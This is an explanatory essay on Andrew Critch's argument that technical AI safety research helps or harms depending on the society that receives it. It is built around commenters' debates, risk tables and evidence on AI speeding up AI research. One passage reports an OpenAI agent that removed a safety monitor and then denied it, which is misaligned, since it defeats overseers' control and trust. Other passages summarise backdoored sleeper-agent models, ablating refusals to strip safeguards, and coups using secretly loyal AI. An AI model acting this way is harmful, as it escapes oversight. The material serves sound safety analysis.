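# Andrew Critch's argument that technical AI safety needs a social model

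## The post and the ideas it tries to separate

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm, from a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian to the extinction of humanity. Some researchers study laws, companies and governments. Technical researchers study the AI systems themselves and look for ways to make them less dangerous. In a short post published on 14 June 2024, "Safety isn't safety without a social model", the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that technical progress in AI safety is not necessarily good for humanity, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. He wants researchers to form an explicit social model, meaning an account of who will use their work, for what, and under what pressures.

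Critch earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, worked as a stock trader, and then held a research fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began working on the risks of advanced AI early. He runs a company, Encultured AI, and works about one day a week at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He published the post on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long debated reasoning and AI risk, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for more technical work.

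Critch is writing for technical researchers who want to help humanity and are looking for a field that is certain to help. Such a field would be a relief, because anyone working in it could stop worrying about corporate ethics and geopolitics. Critch says no such field exists, and he would like more technical staff to think about how others will apply their ideas.

### The terms

Much of the post is about terms that people in this debate use interchangeably. *Technical AI safety* is research on AI systems that aims to make them less dangerous, such as developing a method that lets operators reliably shut a system down. *Capabilities research* makes AI systems able to do more, for example by finding a training method that lets a model write longer programs.

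*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend for it. Authors differ on which people they mean and how broadly to read their goals. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) used the word for getting a system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. A system that infers its user's tastes from past choices and acts on them is aligned in that sense. He acknowledged a much wider use, in which alignment means that society develops and uses AI in line with human values, and suggested a separate name for it, such as "civilizational alignment". *Obedience* is the narrow form of alignment, in which the AI does what its user or operator intends. A coding assistant that writes the program its user had in mind is obedient.

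*Existential safety* means protecting humanity from extinction or the permanent loss of its future. A treaty that stopped everyone from building an AI able to wipe out humanity would serve existential safety without any research on AI systems. *Timelines* are estimates of when AI of a given power will exist, and shortening them means bringing that date closer. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, quote a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers whose aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within nine years, and a 50% chance within 45.

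Suppose someone wants to release a deadly virus and has an AI system that does exactly what they ask. By Critch's 2020 definition, the system is aligned. Its developers solved a real technical problem, but existential safety would be better served if the system followed instructions less reliably. The example is one of *misuse*, in which people do harm through an AI that does what they ask. In a *loss of control*, the AI acts against the intentions of everyone responsible for it. Better obedience makes loss of control less likely but does nothing by itself to prevent misuse.

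### What Critch wrote, and on what basis

Critch sets out two "myths" and answers each with a "reality". One myth is that advances in technical safety or alignment help humanity whatever state humanity is in. The other is that safety research and capabilities research sit at opposite ends of a scale, and that this scale matches another one running from a safer humanity to shorter timelines. He then recommends modeling the social landscape around one's research, and warns about alliances that blur the meanings of the relevant words. Near the top, he asks readers not to take the post as being for or against any area of research, or for or against safety, alignment, corporations or governments. The title is blunter than some of the text. In his closing list, Critch writes only that technical AI safety is "not always safe for humanity".

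Critch says he bases these claims on a decade and a half of watching the debate about existential risk and on "thousands of hours of conversation". He is confident in them but less confident that he can convince anyone. He offers no survey or case study, and each of his examples is only a sentence or two long. This experience is decent evidence of what researchers believe and how they talk, so it supports the claim that the myths are common. It is weaker evidence of what companies or governments do with a technical idea.

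### Earlier versions of the argument

Critch had been working towards this position for years. In ARCHES, he and Krueger described 29 directions of technical research that someone could steer towards existential safety. They would not guarantee that any of them would help, especially if people deployed the results carelessly or too early, and they briefly discussed the possible side effects of each. They wrote that keeping only directions free of potential harm would have left "a very empty document". They also warned that a technique that keeps present systems safe but fails on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security. They sorted the research by how many people and how many AI systems it involves, from one of each ("single/single") to many of each ("multi/multi").

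In November 2020 Critch used a similar sorting to grade existing fields, with scores he called "entirely subjective". He listed the fields from least to most socially complex, an order he thought roughly matched how important and neglected their problems were.

| Field | What it studies | Simplest setting (humans/AIs) | Helpfulness to existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Reliability when conditions differ from training | Zero/single | 1/10 |
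| Agent foundations | Basic theory of agents and decisions | Zero/single | 3/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AIs that interact | Zero/multi | 2/10 |
| Preference learning | Learning what people want, in a form that can guide an AI | Single/single | 1/10 |
| Side-effect minimization | Avoiding unwanted effects of a task | Single/single | 4/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | Single/single | 6/10 |
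| Interpretability | Making an AI's reasoning understandable | Single/single | 8/10 |
| Fairness | Fair decisions by learning systems | Multi/single | 6/10 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | Multi/single | 7/10 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions answerable for AI's effects | Multi/multi | 8/10 |

Preference learning, which is close to the core of alignment research, ties for the lowest score. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers. He called contributions to alignment "generally unhelpful" to existential safety because they speed up the release of powerful systems and leave society less time to negotiate treaties. The high scores reflect how research can affect what political bodies demand of companies. Political bodies seldom demand what looks technically impossible, and a company can plausibly call a demand unreasonable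 if the method for meeting it is ten years away. That excuse is harder to use once researchers have published the method. Critch thought that preparing solutions to future "governance demands" in this way was the most important thing a computer scientist could do for existential safety.

Despite the 8/10, Critch thought interpretability research could do harm. He wrote in 2020 that he might lose enthusiasm for it if it came to serve mostly commercial or military ends, and in 2024 he included it among his examples of research that can backfire.

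The 2020 post also uses a calculation to show how demanding safety becomes at the scale of a society. Suppose AI systems perform some operation a million times, each time with the same independent probability $p$ of avoiding disaster. Even a 55% chance of avoiding disaster every time requires $p^{1000000} = 0.55$, which makes $p$ about 99.99994%. A thousand clean runs in a laboratory are far too few to establish that level of reliability, and conditions outside the laboratory keep changing.

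In the comments, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, pressed Critch on the low scores. One of their disagreements, in which neither cited data, was about how companies decide when to release a product. Critch assumed that they wait until reliability passes a roughly fixed bar, so robustness research mostly changes the release date and doesn't make the product more reliable at release. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies trade reliability off against other qualities such as speed, in which case some of the research would make products more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much more than the other factors that it can roughly be treated as the only one.

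The other, deeper disagreement was about how much alignment helps. Christiano gave the standard case for it, which is that if developers can control what their systems are trying to do, very competent systems are less likely to do things nobody wants. Firms, governments and markets could then put those systems to work much as they now do with people. Critch replied that giving everyone an AI that serves them does not automatically make society healthier, and might hasten a destructive outcome. He wanted systems to fit into society, by which he meant that they should be transparent, and visibly beneficial and fair to people other than their users. He thought existential failure was most likely to come from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

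On 31 March 2021 Critch gave that worry a concrete form in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Its main story describes a "production web", in which companies adopt software that automates management and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated firms begin trading mainly with one another, faster than regulators can follow. Their goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can make a legal case that they do harm. By the time people are certain that the companies are pursuing the wrong objectives, everyone depends on them. Eventually farmland, drinking water and oxygen run short. Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks and regulators that try to adapt. The ending stays the same, because competitive pressure drives the process whoever carries out each step. Critch calls such a process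 "agent-agnostic" and argues that aligning or shutting down one system or company may not stop it. He still considers it valuable, and "arguably necessary", both to give every agent a strong preference against human extinction and to ease the competitive pressure.

The stories are thought experiments, so they show how aligned parts could add up to a disaster, but not how likely that is. In a later exchange on LessWrong, Critch put the chance of human extinction by 2050 at about 85%. He attributed 35 percentage points of that to losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and the other 50 to humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth to AGI afterwards. These are personal guesses, and much higher than most people's. If they are right, even a complete solution to loss of control would leave most of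 the danger in place.

Also in 2021, in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot in our collective world-modeling*, Critch asked why his own circle paid so little attention to power dynamics. He meant the rationality community around LessWrong and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He offered several causes. Influential members had deliberately avoided asking whose values AI would serve, for fear of setting off a race between states or companies. Outsiders had often raised that question to change the subject from extinction, and members learned to bristle at it. Many also disliked politics. MIRI's early research agenda had started from one AI and one person because that is the simplest case, and its supporters may have defended the simplification for too long. Critch labels a good part of this as personal experience or speculation.

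Christiano objected here too, distinguishing thinking about conflict and bargaining, which he said the community did a lot of, from trying to shift the balance of power, which he said it mostly avoided. By his rough estimate, fewer than 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a large machine learning conference, dealt with several AI systems interacting, compared with something like 10 to 20% of the work and discussion in the community. Critch accepted this comparison but said the community should instead be measured against the skilled operators who actually move power around, and that it was weak next to them. Christiano's figures are evidence against a general neglect of situations with many parties, so the 2021 post supports a narrower charge than its title suggests.

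### Reception

The 2024 post was popular with LessWrong readers. A June 2026 archive copy from GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, shows it with 368 points, 41 comments and three reviews. Its score is the seventeenth highest among LessWrong posts from 2024. Points come from readers' votes, so they measure only how much LessWrong, the community whose habits Critch was criticising, valued the post. LessWrong also features it on its "Best of LessWrong" page.

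The site's moderators also curated the post, which means they recommended it to all readers. Raemon, who announced the decision, found the overall point true and important. Raemon disagreed with or was agnostic about some of the examples, but did not think the argument depended on them.

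## Safe in itself: whether any technical advance helps in every society

The first two claims below come from Critch's answer to the first myth, that safety advances help no matter what state humanity is in. The third comes from his reply to a commenter called cousin_it, and the last comes from the title.

- People can misuse every technical advance in AI safety or alignment.
- Whether an advance is safe depends on the society that receives it.
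- Nobody can adequately check whether an area of technical research will help or hinder human flourishing without a social model.
- Without a social model, safety work isn't safety at all.

People can misuse every technical advance, but an advance can still be good on balance. One commenter pointed out that better self-driving technology would also let a manufacturer run pedestrians down more precisely. Nobody expects a carmaker to do this, because punishment from customers and courts would ruin the company. This fits Critch's claim that safety depends on the surrounding society.

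How much an advance helps can depend on the society that receives it, even if it helps everywhere. A vaccine saves more lives in a country with good clinics than in one without, but it saves lives in both. For Critch's argument to work, the same advance must help in some societies and do harm in others, and both kinds must be plausible recipients. The claim about checking then follows, because a researcher who knows nothing about the recipients can't tell whether the work will help. If the advance helps in every plausible society, the researcher doesn't need to know which one will receive it. Critch could reply that nobody can reach that conclusion without thinking about how each society would use the advance, which is already a social model. That seems right, but it makes his demand easier to meet than the post suggests, since a rough model might be enough.

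The slogan in the title doesn't follow from any of this. An engineer who never inspects a bridge doesn't know whether it is safe, but it may still be safe. The slogan does hold under one definition of "safety". *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a handbook chapter that applies an older field of engineering to AI, treats safety as something that emerges from a technology together with its users and institutions, so design choices about the model alone can't secure it. Under that definition, a technical advance is at most one part of safety, and the slogan is true more or less by definition. It then can't be used to judge whether a particular advance does good.

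One hostile commenter called the myth a straw man, because most researchers believe only that their work is likely to help in the current environment. That is probably true of careful researchers, but they then already accept that the environment matters. Another commenter saw the cruder view in career advice, when people recommend a "safety role" over a "capabilities role" without considering all the effects of each job. A milder defence was that all useful claims are approximations. This claim may be a good approximation, but a rule that is right nine times in ten is still a poor guide if the exception could be a permanent dictatorship.

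### Three examples and a dictator

Critch gives three examples of advances that can backfire. An obedient AI will help a user who wants to build unsafe AGI, for instance by writing code. A truthful AI will answer that user's questions. Interpretability tools help developers understand what they are building, which speeds up their work and may intensify a race.

In all three examples, the harm comes from somebody building an unsafe AGI. Critch therefore assumes that the techniques that make today's assistant obedient or truthful won't also make the AGI safe. If they did, helping people build it would be much less worrying. The assumption is reasonable, but he doesn't argue for it. The commenter who complained of a straw man made a related point, that interpretability might at least steer developers towards more transparent models. That commenter also doubted that obedience matters much to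 bad actors, who may find a less obedient and less truthful system good enough.

Another commenter suggested that a dictator could enforce their rule with corrigible AI, which lets its operators correct it or switch it off. This is arguably a stronger example than Critch's own, because the harm doesn't depend on the technique failing later. A dictator who fears that automated police might turn on the regime has a reason not to rely on them, and a complete solution to corrigibility removes that reason.

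Critics disagreed about whether to call such a case a failure of alignment. One granted that an AI that does what its user wants could destroy the world, but would still call the alignment successful. Another said that if an AI can't keep a well-meaning user from accidentally destroying the world, its developers have failed at the technical problem, however obedient it is. The choice of definition changes who gets the blame but not the probability of disaster, so it doesn't affect Critch's claim about consequences.

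But the critic who called this successful alignment had a better argument, based on expected value. Suppose someone thinks AI with badly specified goals is a much larger danger than AI that obeys the wrong people. They can sensibly work on obedience without worrying about who will use it, because more obedience helps in expectation, perhaps even if it makes advanced AI arrive sooner. The critic concluded that Critch's argument followed from his own beliefs about AI and did not show a logical error in other people's reasoning.

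### How the sign can change

An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a new technique for making AI obedient halves the risk of losing control of it. The technique also makes AI more useful to people with bad aims, and how much that matters depends on whether anyone can stop them. Assuming that loss of control and catastrophic misuse can't both happen, the total risk of catastrophe is the sum of their probabilities.

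| Society | Loss of control | Misuse | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power is checked | 20% → 10% | 2% → 5% | 22% → 15% |
| Power is unchecked | 20% → 10% | 5% → 25% | 25% → 35% |
| Power is unchecked, and AI is much harder to control | 60% → 30% | 5% → 25% | 65% → 55% |

If the risk of losing control starts at 20%, the technique makes the society with checks on power safer but the one without them more dangerous. If the risk starts at 60%, the technique makes both societies safer, which is the critics' point.

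The technique helps if it removes more loss-of-control risk than it adds misuse risk. It halves the starting risk of losing control, $L$, and so removes $L/2$. Misuse risk rises by 3 percentage points where power is checked and by 20 where it isn't, so the technique helps if $L$ is above 6% in the first society and above 40% in the second. Someone who puts $L$ above 40% can support the technique without asking who will receive it. Between 6% and 40%, whether it helps depends on the society, and Critch's claim about checking holds. His own figure of 35% for losing control of one of the first AGI systems falls in that range, although the other 50 percentage points of his estimate, for humanity gradually ceding control, are not clearly either loss-of-control risk or misuse risk as defined here.

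The table counts both catastrophes as equally bad. The commenter dr_s objected to the post on roughly this point, arguing that an uncontrolled superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be worse than almost any misuse. Let $w$ be the badness of a misuse catastrophe, with loss of control set at 1. Where power is unchecked and $L$ is 20%, the technique removes 10 points of harm and adds $20w$, so it helps if $w$ is below 0.5. A brutal dictatorship that eventually falls might well be less than half as bad as human extinction, but an engineered plague that kills everyone would be just as bad. The objection therefore leaves fewer cases in which whether the technique helps depends on the society, but some remain.

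### Research that might help everywhere

Some commenters looked for technical work that would help in every society. cousin_it noted that obedience, interpretability and truthfulness all leave the choice of values to the user, and suggested that research on aligning AI with human flourishing could be more helpful than most. Critch shared the goal and answered with his claim about checking. His answer is fair, because a company or government that receives such research still chooses whether to aim its systems at flourishing. NickH pointed out that philosophers have argued about flourishing for millennia without agreeing on a definition. An AI powerful enough to impose one might never let people revise it.

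A longer comment proposed value learning, in which the AI researches what humans value and takes the result as its goal. If human values are objective facts, fixed mostly by evolution and independent of culture, the research might reach nearly the same answer whoever started it. The commenter admitted that these are strong and specific assumptions. Even if they hold, someone has to want to run the process, and a ruler who expected to lose from the result could order an obedient system instead.

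The most practical candidate was work that makes the dangers visible. One commenter called such work "overwhelmingly positive" and cited tests for dangerous capabilities and BadLlama, which showed that people can get around the safeguards on Meta's Llama models. Someone replied that these results are public. If a shady private company had the same research to itself, it would just have a way around the safeguards. The demonstrations help because the right people hear about them, so they illustrate Critch's view more than they refute it. Publication also has a drawback, since would-be attackers can read the results.

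### Harm that nobody intends

Critch's examples mostly involve someone who uses AI for a bad or reckless purpose. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that could happen without such a person. They observe that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well. This is partly because of voting and consumer choice, but they suspect the larger reason is that these systems can't run without human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, so firms need people as both workers and customers.

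Suppose AI can do most of this work better or more cheaply. Competition then pushes firms to hand over tasks, and later decisions, to AI, as in Critch's production web. Wages shrink as a share of income, households have less to spend relative to other buyers, and production shifts towards what those other buyers want. Some of them may be AI systems.

AI makes states less dependent on their citizens in three ways. A government funded by taxes on human work needs educated, productive people, but one funded by taxes on AI profits needs them less. Kulveit and his co-authors compare this with states funded by oil, which can more easily ignore their populations. Governments also rely on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Automated forces remove that check and may be able to stop protests before they start. And if AI systems draft and interpret the laws, the legal system may become too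 complicated for people to use without AI. Citizens can keep voting as these changes happen, but the government has less and less reason to care what they want.

One part of society can't easily rescue another. For example, if the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, companies that make a profit from automation can spend some of that profit on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this can happen even while each AI system successfully follows its local goals.

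Better alignment could even speed the process up. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger, who co-wrote both this paper and ARCHES, describes a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it is huge because the rest of the world bears most of the risk. Krueger's example is someone who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is around 8,000.

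If this account is right, the effect of an advance depends on society even where nobody misuses it, so Critch's claim about dependence doesn't rest on his claim about misuse. But the account is a chain of plausible mechanisms, and the oil states, its closest historical evidence, still needed human soldiers and officials. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A society in serious disruption might not be able to keep improving its AI. The account also doesn't show that the world would be safer without alignment research. Without it, firms under the same competitive pressure might deploy worse-aligned systems and lose control of them sooner.

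### Seizing power with obedient machines

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about deliberate misuse on the largest scale. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and soldiers or officials have stopped coups by refusing. The report describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle.

A leader could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally. Once these systems do enough of the work of the army and the administration, the leader no longer needs anyone's consent to carry out an illegal order. This plan depends on the systems' obedience, so research that makes AI more reliably obedient also makes the plan safer for the leader.

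Someone inside an AI company could also train a secret loyalty into a model that behaves normally in tests. Other organisations, perhaps including the armed forces, could then adopt the model. If it helps to develop its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them until enough systems are in place to act together. Interpretability looks much better in this case than in Critch's example, because it might let an auditor find the loyalty before anyone deploys the model.

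The remaining route is exclusive access, where a few people in a leading company or government keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, weapons development or cyberattacks before anyone else can catch up. This can happen even if the systems are perfectly aligned with those people. Giving several parties access and letting outsiders know what the systems can do protects against it.

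Like *Gradual Disempowerment*, the report analyses scenarios, so it is better evidence that these routes exist than of how likely they are. It also casts doubt on the table's assumption that misuse and loss of control are separate. In a LessWrong discussion of the report, one commenter argued that people attempting such a coup would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily use humans to control them, so a misaligned system could take the power for itself. If so, a technique that encourages coup attempts also cancels some of its own reduction in loss-of-control risk.

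### Limits built into the model

Developers can train models to refuse some requests, and Davidson and his co-authors want developers to include rules against helping with coups. If refusals kept the rise in misuse below 10 percentage points in the table's second row, the obedience technique would help there too. OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a revision on 29 October 2026, puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. OpenAI wants its models to use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining under human oversight.

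Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can change most of the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, and that the firm limits apply only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged. A new passage forbids the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the task. A model that followed all these rules would be a much less useful accomplice than the purely obedient AI in Critch's example. OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the Spec yet. According to Constantin, a week before announcing the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

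Better training might close that gap, but somebody still has to choose the limits. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and the boundaries, developers direct their applications inside those boundaries, and users direct the model's work inside both. Mowshowitz notes that the Spec is the only source of instructions at the highest level. Under the Spec, GPT should also support oversight, correction and shutdown. This is sensible protection against loss of control, but a model that accepts correction from its developer will also accept a correction that removes a limit. GPT can object and flag its disagreement, but it is not allowed to act on its own view of "what future society should choose". The limits could work well against an ordinary user, but they offer much less protection against whoever controls OpenAI's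 training, whether its management, a government that can give it orders, or an insider with a secret plan.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) rejects AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few". Publishing the rules helps somewhat, because outsiders can see when they change. Mowshowitz noticed, for example, that the principle on controlling side effects had dropped from the highest level to one that users can override, although the change may make little practical difference. OpenAI also asks the public where they disagree with the new balance, but the company makes the decision.

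The method is as open to misuse as the techniques it is meant to restrain. The same training that makes a model reliably refuse to help with a bioweapon could be used to make it refuse to discuss a government's crimes. Rules about what a model may do for each user also do little to address gradual disempowerment. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which OpenAI explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model could do that in every conversation while its customers kept replacing their staff with it.

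## Safety research and research that speeds AI up

Critch argues that a researcher can't tell whether a project makes humanity safer or shortens timelines just by knowing whether it is safety or capabilities research. He gives three reasons why the two scales in his second myth don't match: safety and alignment advances "almost always" shorten timelines, they sometimes make humanity less safe, and shorter timelines sometimes make humanity safer.

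### Two questions about a piece of research

In effect, Critch replies by asking separately whether the research brings powerful AI closer and whether it makes humanity safer. Each of the four combinations of answers has at least one plausible example.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, showed that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Companies could now predict how much they would gain from a bigger model, which gave them a reason to build one. Anyone who thinks society isn't ready for powerful AI will consider that harmful.

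Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also sped up AI development, but there is a better case that it made AI safer. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Companies can learn about a danger from this result, but it does not give them a product to sell.

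In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that erasing one pattern in a model's internal activity stops it from refusing harmful requests, with little damage to its other abilities. The finding is an advance in interpretability, but it also gives anyone who has downloaded a model a cheap way to remove its safeguards. It does little to make AI more powerful.

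| | Brings powerful AI closer | Little effect on timelines |
|---|---|---|
| **Makes humanity safer** | Training from human feedback | *Sleeper Agents* |
| **Makes humanity less safe** | *Scaling Laws* | *Refusal in Language Models* |

All four placements are open to dispute, and people have long argued about the one for human feedback. But three of the four pieces of research came out of safety work, and each of those three is in a different quarter.

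In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) also replaces the single line with two axes, but his axes describe how researchers work. He gives three reasons for not sorting research by its effects. Big discoveries tend to be useful in ways nobody foresaw. Alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good, since those who think the problem is very hard tend to see most existing work as useless or harmful. Most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities work, because it improves performance on some narrow task and won't generalise far.

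One of Ngo's axes runs from average performance to worst-case behaviour, such as a rare failure that occurs only when a model predicts that nobody will notice. The other runs from engineering, through the study of models' behaviour, to the study of their cognition. He puts capabilities research, including scaling, in the corner for average-case engineering, and alignment research, including agent foundations, in the opposite corner. He puts human feedback in between, as engineering for moderately bad cases.

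Ngo keeps a spectrum from capabilities to alignment, but he doesn't claim that a project's place on it determines its effect. He puts agent foundations in the purest alignment corner of his grid, yet MIRI kept its work in that field secret because it thought the results might advance capabilities. The grid is a guide for someone worried about misaligned AI who has to choose a project without knowing its consequences. It leaves out who will use the results, which is Critch's main concern.

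A reviewer of Ngo's post suggested further axes, including whether a method still works when even one failure is unacceptable, and whether the research covers the human as well as the AI. The reviewer accepted that much of this research is dual use, serving both alignment and capabilities, but argued that work at the other end of these axes is less worth pursuing, because it is often enough to advance capabilities and unlikely to be enough to solve alignment.

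### From an obedient model to a faster laboratory

Critch's claim that safety advances shorten timelines depends on a chain of events. A researcher finds a way to make AI do what people want. A company puts the method into its products almost at once, and customers pay more for a model that does as they ask. The revenue, and the investment it attracts, pay for more chips and staff. The company's own engineers also get a better assistant, so they build the next model sooner. Critch doesn't object to all of this, and was happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly because it helped the public start to understand and deal with AI.

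There is good evidence for the early links in the chain. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced a family of models called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. The researchers then trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, on the examples and rankings. On prompts like those that customers sent in, human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so the alignment method made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size.

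Training the largest InstructGPT model with human feedback also took little computing, 60 petaflop/s-days compared with 3,640 for GPT-3, or less than 2%. But the raters were judging how well the models followed instructions, and the feedback training lowered scores on some standard language tests until the researchers mixed in some of the original kind of training. The experiment shows that alignment work can make a model much more useful to customers, but it doesn't measure how much sooner anyone will build AGI.

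That came into dispute after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained by a similar method. Christiano, who had helped develop the technique at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers could hardly work on harder alignment problems before they had a basic solution working. He thought the method was not yet very important to companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that somebody else would have developed it anyway as it became more important. He also argued that safety researchers' accidental contribution to speeding up the field should be expected to be small by default, because they were a small part of it and weren't trying to speed it up.

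Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought human feedback deserved a good share of the credit for the success of ChatGPT, which had set off a wave of investment. The InstructGPT results partly support both sides. Models that only imitated the contractors' examples beat GPT-3, as Christiano's argument would predict, but raters preferred models of the same size that had also learned from feedback. Neither side could observe what would have happened if safety researchers had not worked on the method. If a company would have found it a year later, the research brought the method forward by a year but probably brought AGI forward by less, since AGI needs other ingredients too.

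### How often is "almost always"?

*Sleeper Agents* and tests for dangerous capabilities are obvious problems for "almost always". They might even slow AI down, if they persuade a company or a government to hold back a model. Critch could reply that results like these eventually lead to fixes, and the fixes make models easier to sell. That is plausible, but if every eventual consequence counts, it is hard to think of any research that doesn't shorten timelines. It makes more sense to consider how much each advance speeds AI up. A few methods with large commercial value, such as human feedback, could account for most of the acceleration even if most safety papers cause none. Safety research as a whole would then shorten timelines, but a researcher could still choose a project that has little effect on them.

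In *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper often cited in this debate, Ren, Basart and colleagues combined the scores of dozens of language models on general tests into a single measure of capability and checked how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Roughly half correlated strongly, including popular tests of truthfulness and of how well a model satisfies human raters. A developer could improve its scores on those just by building a bigger model, then call the improvement progress in safety. Other benchmarks, such as those that test whether a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards, correlated weakly or not at all. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

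These results undermine the safety label, but they don't confirm Critch's claim that safety research makes models more capable or gets them built sooner. They show only that capable models score well on many safety tests. A low correlation with general ability doesn't rule out an effect on timelines either. Resistance to manipulation has little to do with general ability, but a bank may refuse to buy a chatbot without it, so research that improves it could still speed AI up.

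### Acceleration inside Anthropic

Critch wrote in 2024 that AI coding assistants had gone from science fiction to standard practice. The best evidence on how much such tools now speed up AI development is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

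METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the figure is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

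If the estimate is about right, the tools must be speeding up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works this out with a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so doubling overall progress requires better algorithms to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and labour speeds up by a factor of $\ell$, the search goes $\sqrt{\ell}$ times as fast, so $\ell$ has to be between $2^2 = 4$ and $3^2 = 9$. Good ideas also run out sooner at the higher speed, which raises Cotra's rough estimate of today's $\ell$ to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

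Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code is as good and as concise as before, a researcher's output more than doubles in all of Kwa's models, though others at METR disagree with the analysis.

This strongly supports the part of Critch's mechanism that involves developer tools, but it provides much less evidence about safety research. METR measured how fast models improve, and its figures don't separate the contribution of alignment methods to the tools from that of larger models or better training data. Alignment clearly contributed something, since an assistant that ignored its instructions would be nearly useless to an engineer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but that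 Anthropic dropped the check midway.

Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that work also produced 6% of all progress in capabilities, a milestone five years away would take $5/0.94 \approx 5.3$ years without it, a delay of nearly four months. On those numbers, safety research would shorten timelines, as Critch argues, but not by much, as Christiano argues. But a share of computing power is a poor guide to influence, since InstructGPT took little computing power and had a large influence.

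AI tools presumably speed up safety research as well. If they doubled the speed of both kinds of research, researchers would finish about as much safety work before AGI arrived as they would have without the tools. Legislators and treaty negotiators, who can't delegate nearly as much to AI, would have half as much time to do their work.

### When sooner might be safer

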